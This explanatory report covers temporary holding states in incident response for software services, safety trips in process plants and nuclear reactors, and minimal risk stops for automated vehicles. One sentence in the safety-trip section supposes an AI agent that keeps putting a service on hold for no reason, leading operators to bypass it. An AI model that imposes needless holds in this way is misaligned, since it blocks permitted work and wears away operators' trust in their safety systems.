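# Safe Holding States: The Option Between Acting on an Uncertain Diagnosis and Waiting for a Human

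## What a holding state is and when it beats acting or waiting

A holding state, or hold, is a temporary condition that an operator puts a system in to limit harm before anyone knows the cause of a fault. It differs from a repair, which is meant to remove the cause and works only if the diagnosis is right, and from escalation, which passes a decision to a human with more authority or knowledge. Several fields have a version of the idea. Chemical plants and nuclear reactors have protective systems that bring equipment to a safe state, and trauma surgeons stop the bleeding and leave reconstruction for a later operation. An automated vehicle that cannot continue its trip comes to a stable stop, which the SAE J3016 standard calls a minimal risk condition, as the Stanford Center for Internet and Society explains. Engineers who run large computer services also use holds but have no settled name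 for them. The nearest term is probably "generic mitigation", which *Generic mitigations* (Mace, 2020) uses for any measure that reduces the impact of many different outages.

### An incident at night

A production incident is an event in which a live software system fails, or works badly enough that engineers have to investigate and limit the damage. Suppose one begins at 2:40 in the morning at an online shop. Health checks, the regular heartbeats and test requests that monitoring software uses to check a service, start to fail, and the share of checkouts that end in an error climbs from almost nothing to several per cent. Forty minutes earlier, a deployment put a new version of the checkout software on the live servers. That release is the obvious explanation, but traffic is also unusually heavy and the shop's payment provider has been slow all evening. The operator on watch thinks there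 is a 60 per cent chance that the release caused the problem.

It is reasonable to suspect the release, but with only moderate confidence. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter of its handbook on running large services, recommends starting with recent changes, because a working system tends to keep working until something acts on it. *Failures and Fixes* (Sillito and Kutomi, 2020) analysed thirty incidents, half from interviews with engineers and half from published reports. Ten began with a deployment of code or configuration, and eleven began when usage outgrew some limit of the system. The sample leans towards memorable failures, so these are not base rates, but they are a reason not to assume that the latest release is the cause.

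The operator has three choices. She can roll the servers back to the previous version now. She can page the engineer who knows the checkout code and wait, perhaps 20 minutes, for him to wake up, log in and understand enough to act. Or she can page him and hold in the meantime by stopping the release from spreading to more servers, switching off product recommendations to reduce the load on the database, and queueing new orders for later payment instead of letting them fail. The queue doesn't fix the problem, but it saves orders whether the cause is the release, the traffic or the payment provider.

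A hold normally accompanies a page rather than replacing it, because a degraded service that keeps running without alerting anyone can hide its fault, and then nobody fixes it. In *Site Reliability Engineering*, Murphy, Beyer and colleagues (2016) give the same rule for software that receives implausible configuration data: it should keep operating in its previous state and raise an alert. Mace, however, argues that a well-standardised mitigation can spare an expert a 2 AM page if it will last until morning. That works when the remaining loss is small and the hold is sure to last the night, but neither is assured for a shop with a growing queue of unpaid orders.

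Rolling back a release counts here as a repair rather than a hold, because it helps only if the release, or something that went out with it, is the cause. It can look like a hold because it doesn't require knowing how the release does its damage, and Mace calls it probably the most common generic mitigation. Rolling back can also do harm. In one of Sillito and Kutomi's cases, a responder rightly suspected a release and began to roll it back, then gave up because bad data left in a cache made the old version look broken too. In another, undoing a faulty configuration produced an untested combination of settings, and the service failed again. Faster release schedules add to the risk. In *AI in SRE*, an account of Google's use of AI in operations, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues point out that when dozens of changes land in quick succession, going back to the last good version may also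 remove bug fixes and security patches released since then.

Most incidents don't end with a rollback either. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, classified how Microsoft engineers dealt with serious incidents between 2020 and early 2024. Engineers rolled back a change in 15.2% of incidents and changed the code in 7.6%. In 22.4%, they improvised measures against the symptom, such as tightening the rate limit on one customer whose requests were overloading a service, which is effectively a holding state. Another 19.7% cleared up through the service's own recovery mechanisms, so an early repair would have added unnecessary risk.

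### The vocabulary of failure

The distinction between a control plane and a data plane helps explain why some holds work when a repair does not. *Control planes and data planes*, from Amazon's cloud-computing arm, AWS, describes the control plane as the machinery that adds, deletes and modifies a system's resources and spreads those changes to wherever they must take effect. The data plane does the system's daily work. In the shop, the servers that take orders belong to the data plane, and the tool that installs new versions belongs to the control plane. Control planes tend to have more moving parts and more dependencies, so they are more likely to be out of order during an incident. AWS therefore recommends starting with measures that need only the data plane, such as steering work away from an impaired location, and attempting configuration changes afterwards. A rollback needs the control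 plane, so a hold that doesn't need it is more likely to take effect at 2:40 in the morning.

Engineers also have a family of words for what a system does by design when something in it breaks.

| Term | Behaviour after a fault | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | The system stops its function and moves to a defined condition without unreasonable risk | A faulty steering motor goes limp |
| Fail-degraded | The function continues below normal performance | A car engine in limp-home mode |
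| Fail-operational | The function continues at normal performance | A second steering motor supplies all the force needed |
| Fail-open | Activity continues without the control that failed | A door lock releases when the power goes |
| Fail-closed | Activity stops until the control returns | A door lock stays shut when the power goes |
| Fail-static | The system keeps its last known good settings | Network switches go on forwarding traffic after losing their controller |

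The definitions of fail-safe, fail-degraded and fail-operational follow *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021). Stolte and colleagues wrote their definitions because they found the existing literature inconsistent. Some researchers call a system fail-operational if it keeps full function despite a fault, while others mean that it keeps a core function just long enough to reach a safe stop. Stolte and colleagues add two qualifications that apply well beyond cars. First, the label applies to a system under a particular combination of faults, so a machine can be fail-safe for a broken sensor but unsafe for a broken sensor plus a power cut. Second, the label depends on what is counted as part of the system. A steering motor that goes limp when it fails is fail-safe on its own, but a steering system with two such motors is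 fail-operational if the remaining motor can supply the full force, and fail-degraded if it can supply only enough to drive safely.

The Coder Cafe, a newsletter by a Google engineer, describes the choice between failing open and failing closed as one between availability and control. The engineer works on a service that decides whether disruptions such as machine reboots may go ahead. When such a service fails, planned reboots wait if it fails closed and proceed unchecked if it fails open. After two global outages in late 2025, Cloudflare, which carries web traffic for other companies, put fail-static behaviour ahead of both. Its systems now fall back on the last known good configuration where they can, which Cloudflare calls "fail stale". Otherwise they fail open or closed, depending on whether reduced service is better than none.

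Google's network shows how a machine can choose between acting and holding, and how inconsistently these terms are used. In *Orion*, Ferguson, Gribble and colleagues (2021) describe a central controller that sometimes loses contact with a switch and cannot tell whether the switch is broken or just unreachable. If the controller has lost contact with only a few switches, it routes traffic around them, which the paper calls "fail closed" although traffic keeps flowing. If avoiding the unreachable switches would remove too much capacity, the controller "fails static", leaving the traffic where it is until the switches' state changes or a human intervenes. Ferguson and colleagues report that this happens fairly often and is almost always right, because the fault is usually in the control connection or the controller's own software, and the switches are working.

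All six terms describe behaviour that designers chose in advance. A hold may be one of these behaviours, triggered by hand, or something an operator improvises with the tools available. A safe state is not always a hold, since a plant can shut down safely and never restart.

### Four working criteria

No standard defines what qualifies as a holding state. This report proposes four working criteria: an operator can enter the state without knowing the cause of the problem, the state is stable for a known time, it preserves evidence and later options, and it has a known way out.

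An operator can enter a holding state without knowing the cause of a failure, but still has to recognise what kind of failure it is. Mace gives the example of an operator who moves traffic away from one location because a new release is producing errors there. Half an hour later, the next location receives the release and the operator sees the same errors. Moving the traffic would have helped for longer if the operator had also stopped the release from spreading.

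A holding state may be stable only for a limited time, and the operator needs to know how long before relying on it. *Impact of Controller Failures in Software-Defined Networks* (2019) quotes Google's account of an outage that June, in which parts of the company's network lost their control plane. Google had built the network to fail static for a while, and it ran normally for several minutes. Then routes between some locations disappeared, capacity dropped sharply and users lost access to some cloud regions. That hold would be too short if an engineer needed twenty minutes.

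Hurried action does most of its damage by destroying evidence and options. Restarting a server may wipe the memory contents that would have explained the fault, whereas taking the server out of service and leaving it running keeps them. Google's troubleshooting chapter tells engineers to limit the damage before looking for the root cause, and to save logs as they do so. It suggests that freezing the system can be better than letting it run if a bug may be corrupting data beyond recovery. Sillito and Kutomi describe a responder who tried to speed up a database copy during an incident and accidentally deleted about 300 gigabytes, some of it permanently. In a different incident, which lasted just over 24 hours, the team deliberately switched off features because it ranked data integrity above usability and a quick recovery. Users lost those features in the short run, but the team kept the option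 of a full restoration.

To leave the holding state, the shop must still take payment for its queued orders and turn its recommendations back on. An operator who has changed six settings in a hurry without recording them will have trouble restoring them. Google advises making changes systematically and writing them down, so that the team can return the system to its earlier set-up. A measure that nobody knows how to reverse may still be right in an emergency, but it is a permanent change and calls for the same caution as any other.

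### When holding pays

A hold costs something to enter and to leave, and it reduces losses only for as long as it lasts. Holding while waiting for a human therefore beats waiting alone when

(loss rate before the hold − loss rate during the hold) × waiting time > cost of entering and leaving.

Suppose the shop loses 100 units of value a minute, and the hold cuts that to 40. The engineer will act in 20 minutes, and entering and leaving the hold adds a loss of 500 units from lost features, delayed payments and staff time. Waiting without the hold loses 100 × 20 = 2,000 units, while holding loses 40 × 20 + 500 = 1,300, so the hold saves 700 units.

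Changing any one of the figures far enough reverses the answer. If the engineer is already awake and can act in 5 minutes, the hold saves 300 units but costs 500, leaving the shop 200 worse off. The hold breaks even at a wait of 8 minutes and 20 seconds. With the original 20-minute wait, the hold also no longer produces a net gain if it reduces the loss rate only to 75 units a minute, or if entering and leaving it costs 1,200. The cost of entering and leaving depends heavily on timing. Papapanagiotou and colleagues note that diverting traffic from a group of servers may carry little risk on an ordinary day but a lot during a regional peak, when the other servers have no spare capacity.

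A hold can still be worthwhile with a moderate rate of false alarms. Chen and colleagues found that 11.0% of the incidents that monitors raised in Microsoft's generative AI services were false alarms, against 3.8% in its other services. If a hold on a false alarm saves nothing and loses 500 units, an 11% rate lowers the expected gain from 700 to 568. The rate would have to pass 58% to eliminate the gain.

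The inequality assumes that loss rates are steady and that the hold outlasts the wait. If the shop's queue fills up after 10 minutes, the hold saves 600 units and the gain is only 100. Loss rates can also rise on their own, as in a metastable failure, where an overload sustains itself after its trigger is gone. Holding early is then worth more than the inequality indicates. The inequality applies equally to a human operator and an AI agent, but it does not determine which holds an agent may enter without asking.

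Immediate repair is better than holding or waiting when the repair is quick, the evidence for it is decent and a wrong guess would do little harm. One example is rolling back a release that contains a single small change, on a service whose rollback the team has practised. Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* recommends choosing a "big red button", a simple action that reverts whatever triggered the trouble, before any risky change goes out. Say the shop's rollback takes 5 minutes. If it works, the shop loses 500 units; if it fails harmlessly, the shop waits out the other 15 minutes and loses 2,000. At 60 per cent confidence the average loss is 1,100 units, less than the 1,300 lost by holding, so the operator should roll back. She should hold instead if a mistaken rollback would do more than 500 units of extra damage, for instance because the old software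 couldn't read orders written by the new version. Excessive caution can also waste time. One team in Sillito and Kutomi's study noticed that a memory leak had started at the same time as a configuration change, but left the change in place because nobody could see how it would cause a leak. The team spent hours on memory analysis before finding that the change was the cause.

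## Choosing the safe state in process plants and nuclear reactors

The operator of the online shop had to work out in the middle of the night which measures would limit the damage. Engineers who design chemical plants and nuclear reactors choose those measures years in advance, separately for each hazard, and install equipment that carries them out without waiting for a person. They also estimate how often that equipment will fail to act and how often it will act for no reason.

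### From the sensor to the valve

A vessel in a process plant can burst if too much gas flows into it. To prevent this, a sensor measures the pressure and sends the reading to a logic solver, usually a dedicated computer, which compares it with a fixed limit called the trip point. When the reading exceeds the limit, the logic solver cuts the power to a shut-off valve on the feed line. The valve closes and stops the flow of gas, so the pressure stops rising. This chain of sensor, logic and valve is called a safety instrumented function. It works the same way whether the pressure rose because of a blocked outlet, a stuck control valve or an operator's mistake, so nobody has to diagnose the fault first.

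The main standard for such functions in the process industries is IEC 61511, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published in 2003. It defines a safe state, rather circularly, as the state of the process when safety is achieved. Notes to the definition add that a process may have to pass through several intermediate safe states before the final one, and that some safe states last only while something keeps controlling the process. Designers must write down the safe state for every safety function, the measurements that trigger it and the time the system has to reach it. The process then normally stays in the safe state until someone resets the system, even if the pressure reading that triggered the shutdown drifts back below the limit.

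The second edition of the standard, published in 2016, amended in 2017 and included in the IEC's 2026 pack, requires more. Ed Marszal, an engineer who has worked on the standard's committees, reads out the newer clause in a podcast by the consultancy Kenexis. It requires that the process has reached a stable state and that the system has avoided the hazardous event or sufficiently mitigated it. Marszal advises engineers to include in the safety function only the smallest set of actions sufficient for the hazard in question. In a fired heater, closing two valves on the fuel line prevents an explosion, so both belong to the safety function. Opening the bleed valve between them is part of an orderly shutdown but doesn't prevent the explosion. Including it would add another component whose failure counts against the function's reliability.

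Two safe states can conflict. A vessel with too much pressure can release gas to a flare, which burns it harmlessly. But if many vessels release gas at once, the pressure in the pipe they share may rise so far that one of them can't empty and may rupture. IEC 61511 therefore requires designers to identify states that are safe individually but hazardous in combination.

Many shut-off valves close when they lose power. While the plant is running, an electric current holds a small pilot valve in position, which keeps air pressure on the main valve and holds it open against a spring. When the current stops, the air escapes and the spring closes the valve. A broken wire or a blown fuse has the same effect as a command from the logic solver, so these faults lead to the safe state instead of disabling the protection. Engineers call this de-energise to trip. A function that needs power to act could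 fail without anyone noticing, so the IEC requires such equipment to have backup power and monitoring that detects a broken circuit or a loss of supply. With de-energise to trip, however, a power cut stops the plant even when nothing is wrong with the process.

A plant can sometimes keep running with a fault in its protective equipment. If a redundant part fails, IEC 61511 lets the plant run while technicians repair the part, but only for the repair time the designers assumed in their reliability calculation. If the repair takes longer, the plant must go to its safe state. If the faulty part has no backup and the function acts only on demand, the operator must also use other measures that reduce the risk by at least as much as the working function did.

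### Voting and its two error rates

*TPK4120*, a set of university lecture notes (Vatn, 2022), states that a safety system must act when a real demand arises and stay inactive when there is none. A channel, meaning one sensor with its own signal path, can fail in either respect. A dangerous failure prevents it from signalling for a trip. Automatic self-tests catch some dangerous failures, but others stay hidden until someone tests the equipment or a real emergency arises. A safe failure makes the channel signal for a trip when nothing is wrong, which can cause a spurious trip.

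Designers can reduce either error by installing several channels and choosing a voting rule. In MooN notation, M out of N channels must signal a trip before the function acts. A 1oo1 function has a single channel. A 1oo2 function trips when either of its two channels signals a trip, and a 2oo2 function trips only when both do. A 2oo3 function trips when any two of its three channels signal a trip.

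The average probability of failure on demand is the chance that the function would be out of order if an emergency came at a random moment. If λ<sub>DU</sub> is the rate of dangerous undetected failures in one channel and T is the interval between tests, the chance that the channel has failed by time t after a test is about λ<sub>DU</sub>t, which averages λ<sub>DU</sub>T/2 over the interval. A 1oo2 function is out of order only if both channels have failed, which has a probability of (λ<sub>DU</sub>t)² and averages (λ<sub>DU</sub>T)²/3. A 2oo2 function needs both channels, so it is about twice as likely to be out of order as a single channel. A 2oo3 function stops working when any two channels have failed. Three channels form three pairs, so its average is three times that of 1oo2.

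To compare spurious trip rates, let λ<sub>S</sub> be the rate of safe failures in one channel. A 1oo1 function trips needlessly at the rate λ<sub>S</sub>, and a 1oo2 function at 2λ<sub>S</sub>, because either channel can stop the plant. Under 2oo2 voting, a safe failure in one channel does not trip the plant. If nobody notices the failure, it lasts until the next test, on average half the test interval T away, and the plant trips only if the other channel also fails safe before then. The rate is therefore about 2λ<sub>S</sub> × λ<sub>S</sub> × T/2, or λ<sub>S</sub>²T. A 2oo3 function trips needlessly about three times as often as a 2oo2 function, because it has three pairs of channels.

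An article in the Q2 2024 issue of *PTQ*, a refining magazine, compares these designs assuming 0.02 dangerous undetected failures a year, 0.01 safe failures a year and yearly tests. It calculates the last two trip rates with slightly fuller formulas, 2λ<sub>S</sub>²/(3λ<sub>S</sub> + 2/T) and 6λ<sub>S</sub>²/(5λ<sub>S</sub> + 2/T), which give the same results after rounding.

| Voting | Average probability of failure on demand | Result | Spurious trip rate | Result per year |
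|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | λ<sub>DU</sub>T/2 | 0.01 | λ<sub>S</sub> | 0.01 |
| 1oo2 | (λ<sub>DU</sub>T)²/3 | 0.00013 | 2λ<sub>S</sub> | 0.02 |
| 2oo2 | λ<sub>DU</sub>T | 0.02 | about λ<sub>S</sub>²T | 0.0001 |
| 2oo3 | (λ<sub>DU</sub>T)² | 0.0004 | about 3λ<sub>S</sub>²T | 0.0003 |

Compared with a single channel, a 1oo2 design makes the function 75 times less likely to fail in an emergency but doubles the number of needless trips. A 2oo2 design cuts needless trips by a factor of 100 but doubles the chance of failing in an emergency. A 2oo3 design does much better than a single channel on both counts, but it requires buying and maintaining two more channels.

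*PTQ* warns that these formulas are for comparing designs, not for real calculations. One reason is the assumption that a false call goes unnoticed until the yearly test. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) instead assumes that staff soon discover a channel that has made a false call, and gives 100 hours as a typical upper limit on its time out of service. At 100 hours, Ye's formula gives a 2oo3 trip rate of about 0.000007 a year instead of 0.0003.

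### When channels fail together

The figures in the table leave out common-cause failures, in which several channels fail for the same reason. For example, salty air may corrode two sensors of the same model, or a technician may set both wrongly. The usual way to include such failures is to assume that a fixed share of each channel's failures, β, affects all the channels at once. For 1oo2 and 2oo3 voting, this adds βλ<sub>DU</sub>T/2 to the probability of failure on demand and slightly reduces the part due to independent failures.

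In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) used about 12,000 maintenance records from six oil and gas installations to estimate β at 12% for shutdown valves and 15% for process transmitters, the sensors that measure pressure, level, temperature and flow. A 2013 industry handbook had suggested 5% and 6%. The results varied widely between installations, and some had no common-cause failures in certain equipment groups, so 15% is a reasonable starting point for transmitters but a poor prediction for any particular plant.

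The next table applies 15% to the same example and, only as an illustration, uses the same share for spurious trips. Lundteigen and Rausand point out in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* that spurious trips may have different shared causes, since a stuck actuator can keep a valve from closing but can't make it close too early.

| Voting | Failure on demand, independent channels | Failure on demand, β = 15% | Spurious trips per year, independent channels | Spurious trips per year, β = 15% |
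|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1oo2 | 0.00013 | 0.0016 | 0.02 | 0.0185 |
| 2oo2 | 0.02 | 0.0185 | 0.0001 | 0.0016 |
| 2oo3 | 0.0004 | 0.0018 | 0.0003 | 0.0017 |

The 1oo2 function is now 12 times as likely to fail in an emergency as in the first calculation. Its advantage over 2oo3 has almost disappeared, because shared failures account for most of the remaining risk in both. Adding a third or fourth channel of the same kind wouldn't help much, since shared failures alone contribute 0.0015 in this model. Different types of sensor or separate maintenance would help more. Two of the figures fall slightly because a shared failure disables or trips both channels in one event instead of two.

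The correction can also change a function's official rating. Standards sort safety functions into four safety integrity levels by their probability of failure on demand. Vatn gives the range as 0.0001 to 0.001 for level 3 and 0.001 to 0.01 for level 2. If the voting group were the whole function, both 1oo2 and 2oo3 would drop from level 3 to level 2. Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues warn in an earlier handbook, *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems* (2009), that uncritical calculations can produce extremely good but highly unrealistic figures.

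### The cost of a needless trip

Standards class a failure that trips the plant as "safe" because the plant ends up in its safe state, but shutting down and restarting does harm. Lundteigen and Rausand list lost production, stress on equipment during shutdown and start-up, a higher risk of accidents during the restart, and false alarms that erode confidence in the system. The trip itself may be dangerous, for instance if the valve on the outlet of an oil and gas separator closes while fluid is still coming in. False demands can also come from outside the equipment, as when reflected sunlight sets off a flame detector. A comparable error occurs in software when health checks take working servers out of service.

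Loss of confidence matters because operators can switch a safety function off. Ye notes that frequent spurious trips may lead them to bypass it, temporarily or permanently. In the example above, a 1oo2 function that operators bypass for one week a year is unavailable nearly 2 per cent of the time, about 12 times the 0.16 per cent due to equipment failures. Operators might well respond the same way to an AI agent that kept putting a service on hold for no reason.

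IEC 61511 has required designers to specify a maximum allowable spurious trip rate since its first edition, and Ye quotes the second edition as requiring one for each safety function. The standard doesn't give a formula for calculating the rate. According to Ye, safety engineers often ignore the requirement because they focus on the probability of failure on demand, which determines the safety integrity level.

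Measured data on restarts are fairly old and coarse. In a digest on startups and shutdowns, the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) reports that process safety incidents occur five times more often during startup than during normal operation, a figure from a 1992 survey of large property losses. The CSB also cites a 2010 study of refining, in which half of all process safety incidents happened during startups, shutdowns and other infrequent events. Both figures cover every kind of startup, so neither isolates restarts after a spurious trip. A plausible explanation for the higher risk is that many activities go on at once during startup and staff run many normally automatic systems by hand, as the CSB noted in a 2017 notice to plants about to restart.

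Restart risk can determine which voting rule is safer. In the example with β at 15%, suppose a real emergency arises once every ten years. Choosing 1oo2 over 2oo3 would prevent about 0.00002 accidents a year but cause about 0.017 more spurious trips, or roughly 870 for each accident prevented. If more than one restart in 870 led to an equally bad accident, the plant would be more dangerous overall with 1oo2 than with 2oo3, even though 1oo2 is more likely to work in an emergency.

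### A standby mode without limits

A plant can also reach its intended safe state and then leave it unnoticed. In February 2015, a turbine that recovered energy from exhaust gas tripped at ExxonMobil's refinery in Torrance, California. *Electrostatic Precipitator Explosion* (Marsh, 2023) describes how the automatic safeguards then put the fluid catalytic cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil down into gasoline, into a standby mode called Safe Park. They stopped the feed, injected steam, closed two valves in the catalyst pipes and shut down the main air blower.

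Two days later, while workers prepared to isolate equipment for maintenance, hydrocarbons flowed backwards through the unit into a device that removes dust from exhaust gas with electrically charged plates. The plates spark in normal operation, and the hydrocarbons exploded. Four people were injured, and debris nearly hit tanks of highly toxic hydrofluoric acid. According to the CSB's *ExxonMobil Torrance Refinery Electrostatic Precipitator Explosion* (2017), steam pressure was a critical safeguard in Safe Park, and the steam flow had dropped below a safe level. ExxonMobil had never established safe operating limits for Safe Park or decided when operators should abandon it and shut the unit down. It also reused a 2012 procedure for the maintenance work without properly checking that the old assumptions still held.

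Equipment that protected the unit in normal operation didn't necessarily protect it on standby. One of the two catalyst valves was officially a safety-critical device, but according to the CSB's summary of the case, it couldn't keep air and hydrocarbons apart in Safe Park. The refinery's next owner has since written a Safe Park procedure and confirmed that the steam barrier is adequate. The CSB's *Status Change Summary* adds that the dust-removal device now loses power automatically when the main air blower stops.

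A full shutdown doesn't remove every hazard either. The CSB's digest describes a distillation column in Pascagoula, Mississippi, that exploded in 2002, five weeks after operators shut it down. They believed they had isolated it, but about 1,200 gallons of a chemical prone to exploding remained inside, and steam leaking through closed valves slowly heated the chemical until it decomposed. The explosion injured three workers. The CSB advises plants to keep monitoring temperature and pressure in equipment on standby, and to set conditions for emptying it.

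### Reactors after a scram

Nuclear reactors always need this kind of attention after a shutdown. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains in *Operating Reactor Scram Trending* that a scram is a sudden shutdown, usually by rapid insertion of control rods. The rods absorb neutrons and stop the chain reaction within seconds. In many designs, electromagnets hold the rods above the core and they fall in when the power goes, which is another case of de-energising to trip.

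Scrams are also among the best-documented protective trips in any industry. NukeWorker's *Operating Reactor Scrams*, a tally on a website for people in the nuclear industry, counts a peak of 69 scrams at US reactors in 2013 and an average of 41 a year over the last five full years. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* lists 95 reactors under NRC oversight, one of which had yet to restart, so a typical reactor scrams about once every 2.3 years. About three-fifths of the scrams since 2011 were automatic, and operators started the rest. The NukeWorker tally also gives an average of about 11 days to return to full power in recent years. Many of these scrams were responses to real faults, so the count isn't a spurious trip rate, and some of the 11 days presumably went into repairs.

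Regulators treat even a needless scram as the possible start of an accident. The NRC counts all unplanned scrams per 7,000 hours of operation and follows up on every one, according to the industry paper *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper* (Riti, 2026).

The chain reaction is only part of a reactor's heat source. Fission leaves radioactive fragments in the fuel, and they go on decaying and releasing heat whatever the control rods do. The Way–Wigner approximation gives this decay heat as a fraction of the reactor's earlier power:

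P/P₀ ≈ 0.0622 × [t<sup>−0.2</sup> − (t + T₀)<sup>−0.2</sup>]

Here t is the time since shutdown and T₀ is the time the reactor had been running, both in seconds. After a year at full power, the formula gives these values:

| Time since shutdown | Decay heat as a share of full power |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 6.0% |
| 1 minute | 2.5% |
| 1 hour | 1.0% |
| 1 day | 0.4% |
| 1 week | 0.2% |
| 1 month | 0.1% |

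More detailed models give somewhat higher values in the first hours. Unit 1 at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan produced 1,380 megawatts of heat at full power, so an hour after a scram it would still produce about 14 megawatts, enough to boil away about 22 tonnes of water an hour at atmospheric pressure. A scrammed reactor is therefore in a safe state only while something removes the heat, either an active system that needs pumps and electricity or a passive one that uses gravity and natural circulation.

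Unit 1 had a largely passive cooling system, a pair of isolation condensers. Steam from the reactor rose through pipes into tubes inside a large tank of water, condensed there and ran back down by gravity. This required no pump, but the valves on the pipes had to be open. The pipes ran outside the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor, so a break in one could have let radioactive steam escape. Protective logic closed the valves if it detected a break. The designers made that logic fail safe, so a loss of its control power also produced a signal to close the valves.

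On 11 March 2011, a large earthquake struck at 2:46 p.m. and Unit 1 at Fukushima Daiichi shut down automatically. Its isolation condensers started automatically a few minutes later. They cooled the reactor faster than the operating rules allowed, so the operators stopped them and then ran one of them intermittently by opening and closing a valve. The tsunami arrived about 50 minutes after the earthquake and flooded the plant's electrical equipment, including the batteries that powered the control circuits. The Japanese government's investigation committee concluded that the loss of control power triggered the signal to close the condensers' valves, and that the condensers lost nearly all their function.

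Closing the valves would have been right if a pipe had broken, but the pipes were intact and the other means of cooling were out of action, so the valves should have been open. Shortly before the water came, the operators had also closed a valve on the condenser they were using, so the protective logic was not the only reason the valves were shut. The valves inside the containment may not have closed fully, because they ran on a different power supply that failed at about the same time.

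The flood had also put out the control-room lights that showed valve positions. Staff at the plant's emergency headquarters believed for hours that a condenser was still cooling the reactor. When some of the lights came back on that evening, the operators saw two closed valves and opened them. Steam appeared outside the building but soon stopped, and the operators closed one valve again because they feared the tank had run dry. When they reopened it about three hours later, the fuel had probably begun to melt. Hydrogen from the damaged core blew the top off the reactor building the next afternoon.

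## Bringing an automated vehicle to a minimal risk condition

A car has a simpler safe state than a reactor because a stopped car with its brakes on needs no pumps or cooling water. But traffic keeps moving around it, so how safe it is depends on where it stops and how long it stays there.

### From trigger to standstill

The SAE J3016 standard on levels of driving automation defines a minimal risk condition (MRC) as a stable stop meant to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) is the driving that brings the car to that stop. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), the first part of the ISO 23793 standard on these manoeuvres, lists three kinds of event that can start one: part of the car or its driving system fails, the car is about to leave its operational design domain (the roads, weather and other conditions its designers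 built it to handle), or a person who is supposed to take over does not respond.

Who or what must bring the car to an MRC depends on the level of automation. At level 3, the car drives itself in some conditions, but a human must be ready to take over on request and is responsible for reaching an MRC. A level 3 car may still brake to a stop if nobody responds, but its maker doesn't promise that it will stop in a suitable place. At level 4, the driving system must reach an MRC without help, which is why a level 4 car can run with nobody in it. A level 5 system must do the same, but it has no restricted domain to leave, so only a failure should trigger the manoeuvre.

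When the driving system can no longer continue, it chooses a manoeuvre that suits the car's condition and the traffic, carries it out and then keeps the car stationary. ISO asks for the safest achievable stop, even if the car could stop sooner, and lets the car break traffic rules to reduce risk, for instance by stopping in a lane. Once the manoeuvre begins, the system cannot return to normal driving by itself. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, note that under the ISO standard a human must always take part in resuming the trip. A process plant that has tripped likewise stays shut down until someone resets it.

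The simplest manoeuvre in the standard is a straight stop (type 1), in which the car brakes without steering to follow the lane. An in-lane stop (type 2) adds steering to keep the car in its lane. A road-shoulder stop is harder because the car has to leave the lane safely. ISO covers shoulder stops in a second part of the standard, which was still a draft when Kröger and Brettin wrote. The standard also allows the system to switch types partway through a manoeuvre.

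An MRM doesn't require a diagnosis. ISO doesn't cover how to detect failures because there are so many possible triggers and the industry hasn't agreed on how to classify them. Kröger and Brettin list almost 30, including flash ice, a lost radio connection and violent interference by a passenger. But the system does need to know what the car can still do. In the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), an early industry paper, a car that can still steer, brake, accelerate and detect objects should leave the lane and park. A car with a broken axle, or with several sensors that contradict each other, should stop in its path.

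If a failure disables the driving system altogether, a separate vehicle function can still stop the car. SAE calls this a failure mitigation strategy and doesn't count the result as an MRC. The consortium also recommends that a stopped car stay in place without electrical power, which is similar to the de-energise-to-trip principle in process plants.

### Choosing a place to stop

It is disputed whether a car that stops in a live traffic lane has reached a minimal risk condition (MRC). Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar, argues on the website of the Stanford Center for Internet and Society that the answer should depend on what kept the car from going further. He proposes the term "attainable MRC" for the best condition the car can reach with its driving system in its present state. The "expected MRC" is the best condition a fully working driving system could reach with the same vehicle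 on the same road.

If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, the attainable and expected MRCs are both a stop in the lane. If a collision with a deer destroys critical sensors, the attainable MRC may again be a stop in the lane, but the expected MRC is a stop on the shoulder. In the second case the driving system has failed, even if stopping in the lane was the best remaining option. Smith insists on this distinction because level 4 would otherwise lose its meaning. If an MRC were whatever condition a car reached, any car that could brake by itself would always reach one.

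Other proposals rank stopping places by risk. BSI, the British standards body, ranks designated parking areas as the lowest risk, followed by lay-bys, hard shoulders, soft shoulders, side roads, and bus or cycle lanes. It ranks a stop that completely blocks a traffic lane as the highest. Weather, traffic and the vehicle's load can change the risk of each place. BSI's *Minimal risk events (MRX) for automated vehicles* (2025) also considers the risk of reaching the stopping place, and advises choosing the combination of manoeuvre and stopping place with the lowest overall risk.

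Time matters too. Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues (2021), in *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems*, also call for a hierarchy of MRCs. As Kröger and Brettin summarise their argument, whether an MRC is acceptable depends on how often cars have to stop, how risky the position is and how quickly someone resolves the situation. For a single stop, these ideas combine into a rough sum:

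risk of a stop = risk of the manoeuvre + risk per minute at the stopping place × minutes until the car leaves.

Suppose that reaching the shoulder with damaged sensors adds 5 units of risk, each minute stopped in the lane adds 1 unit, and each minute on the shoulder adds 0.1. If a tow truck takes 30 minutes, stopping in the lane adds 30 units and stopping on the shoulder adds 8. If the car can drive on after 3 minutes, the lane adds 3 units and the shoulder 5.3. The two options are equally risky at about five and a half minutes, so a system that stops in the lane because it expects help soon may have chosen the much riskier option if help is late.

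Road builders could make the choice easier by providing better places to stop. García, Camacho-Torregrosa and colleagues (2026), in *Developing geometric criteria to ensure Minimal Risk Conditions for highly automated vehicles*, compared three options for motorways. The hard shoulder is available almost everywhere but leaves the car close to fast traffic. An emergency refuge lane is a row of parking slots on the far side of the shoulder. A safe harbour is a small car park between the exit and entrance ramps of an interchange, usually behind a barrier. It is the safest of the three, but a damaged car may not be able to reach one.

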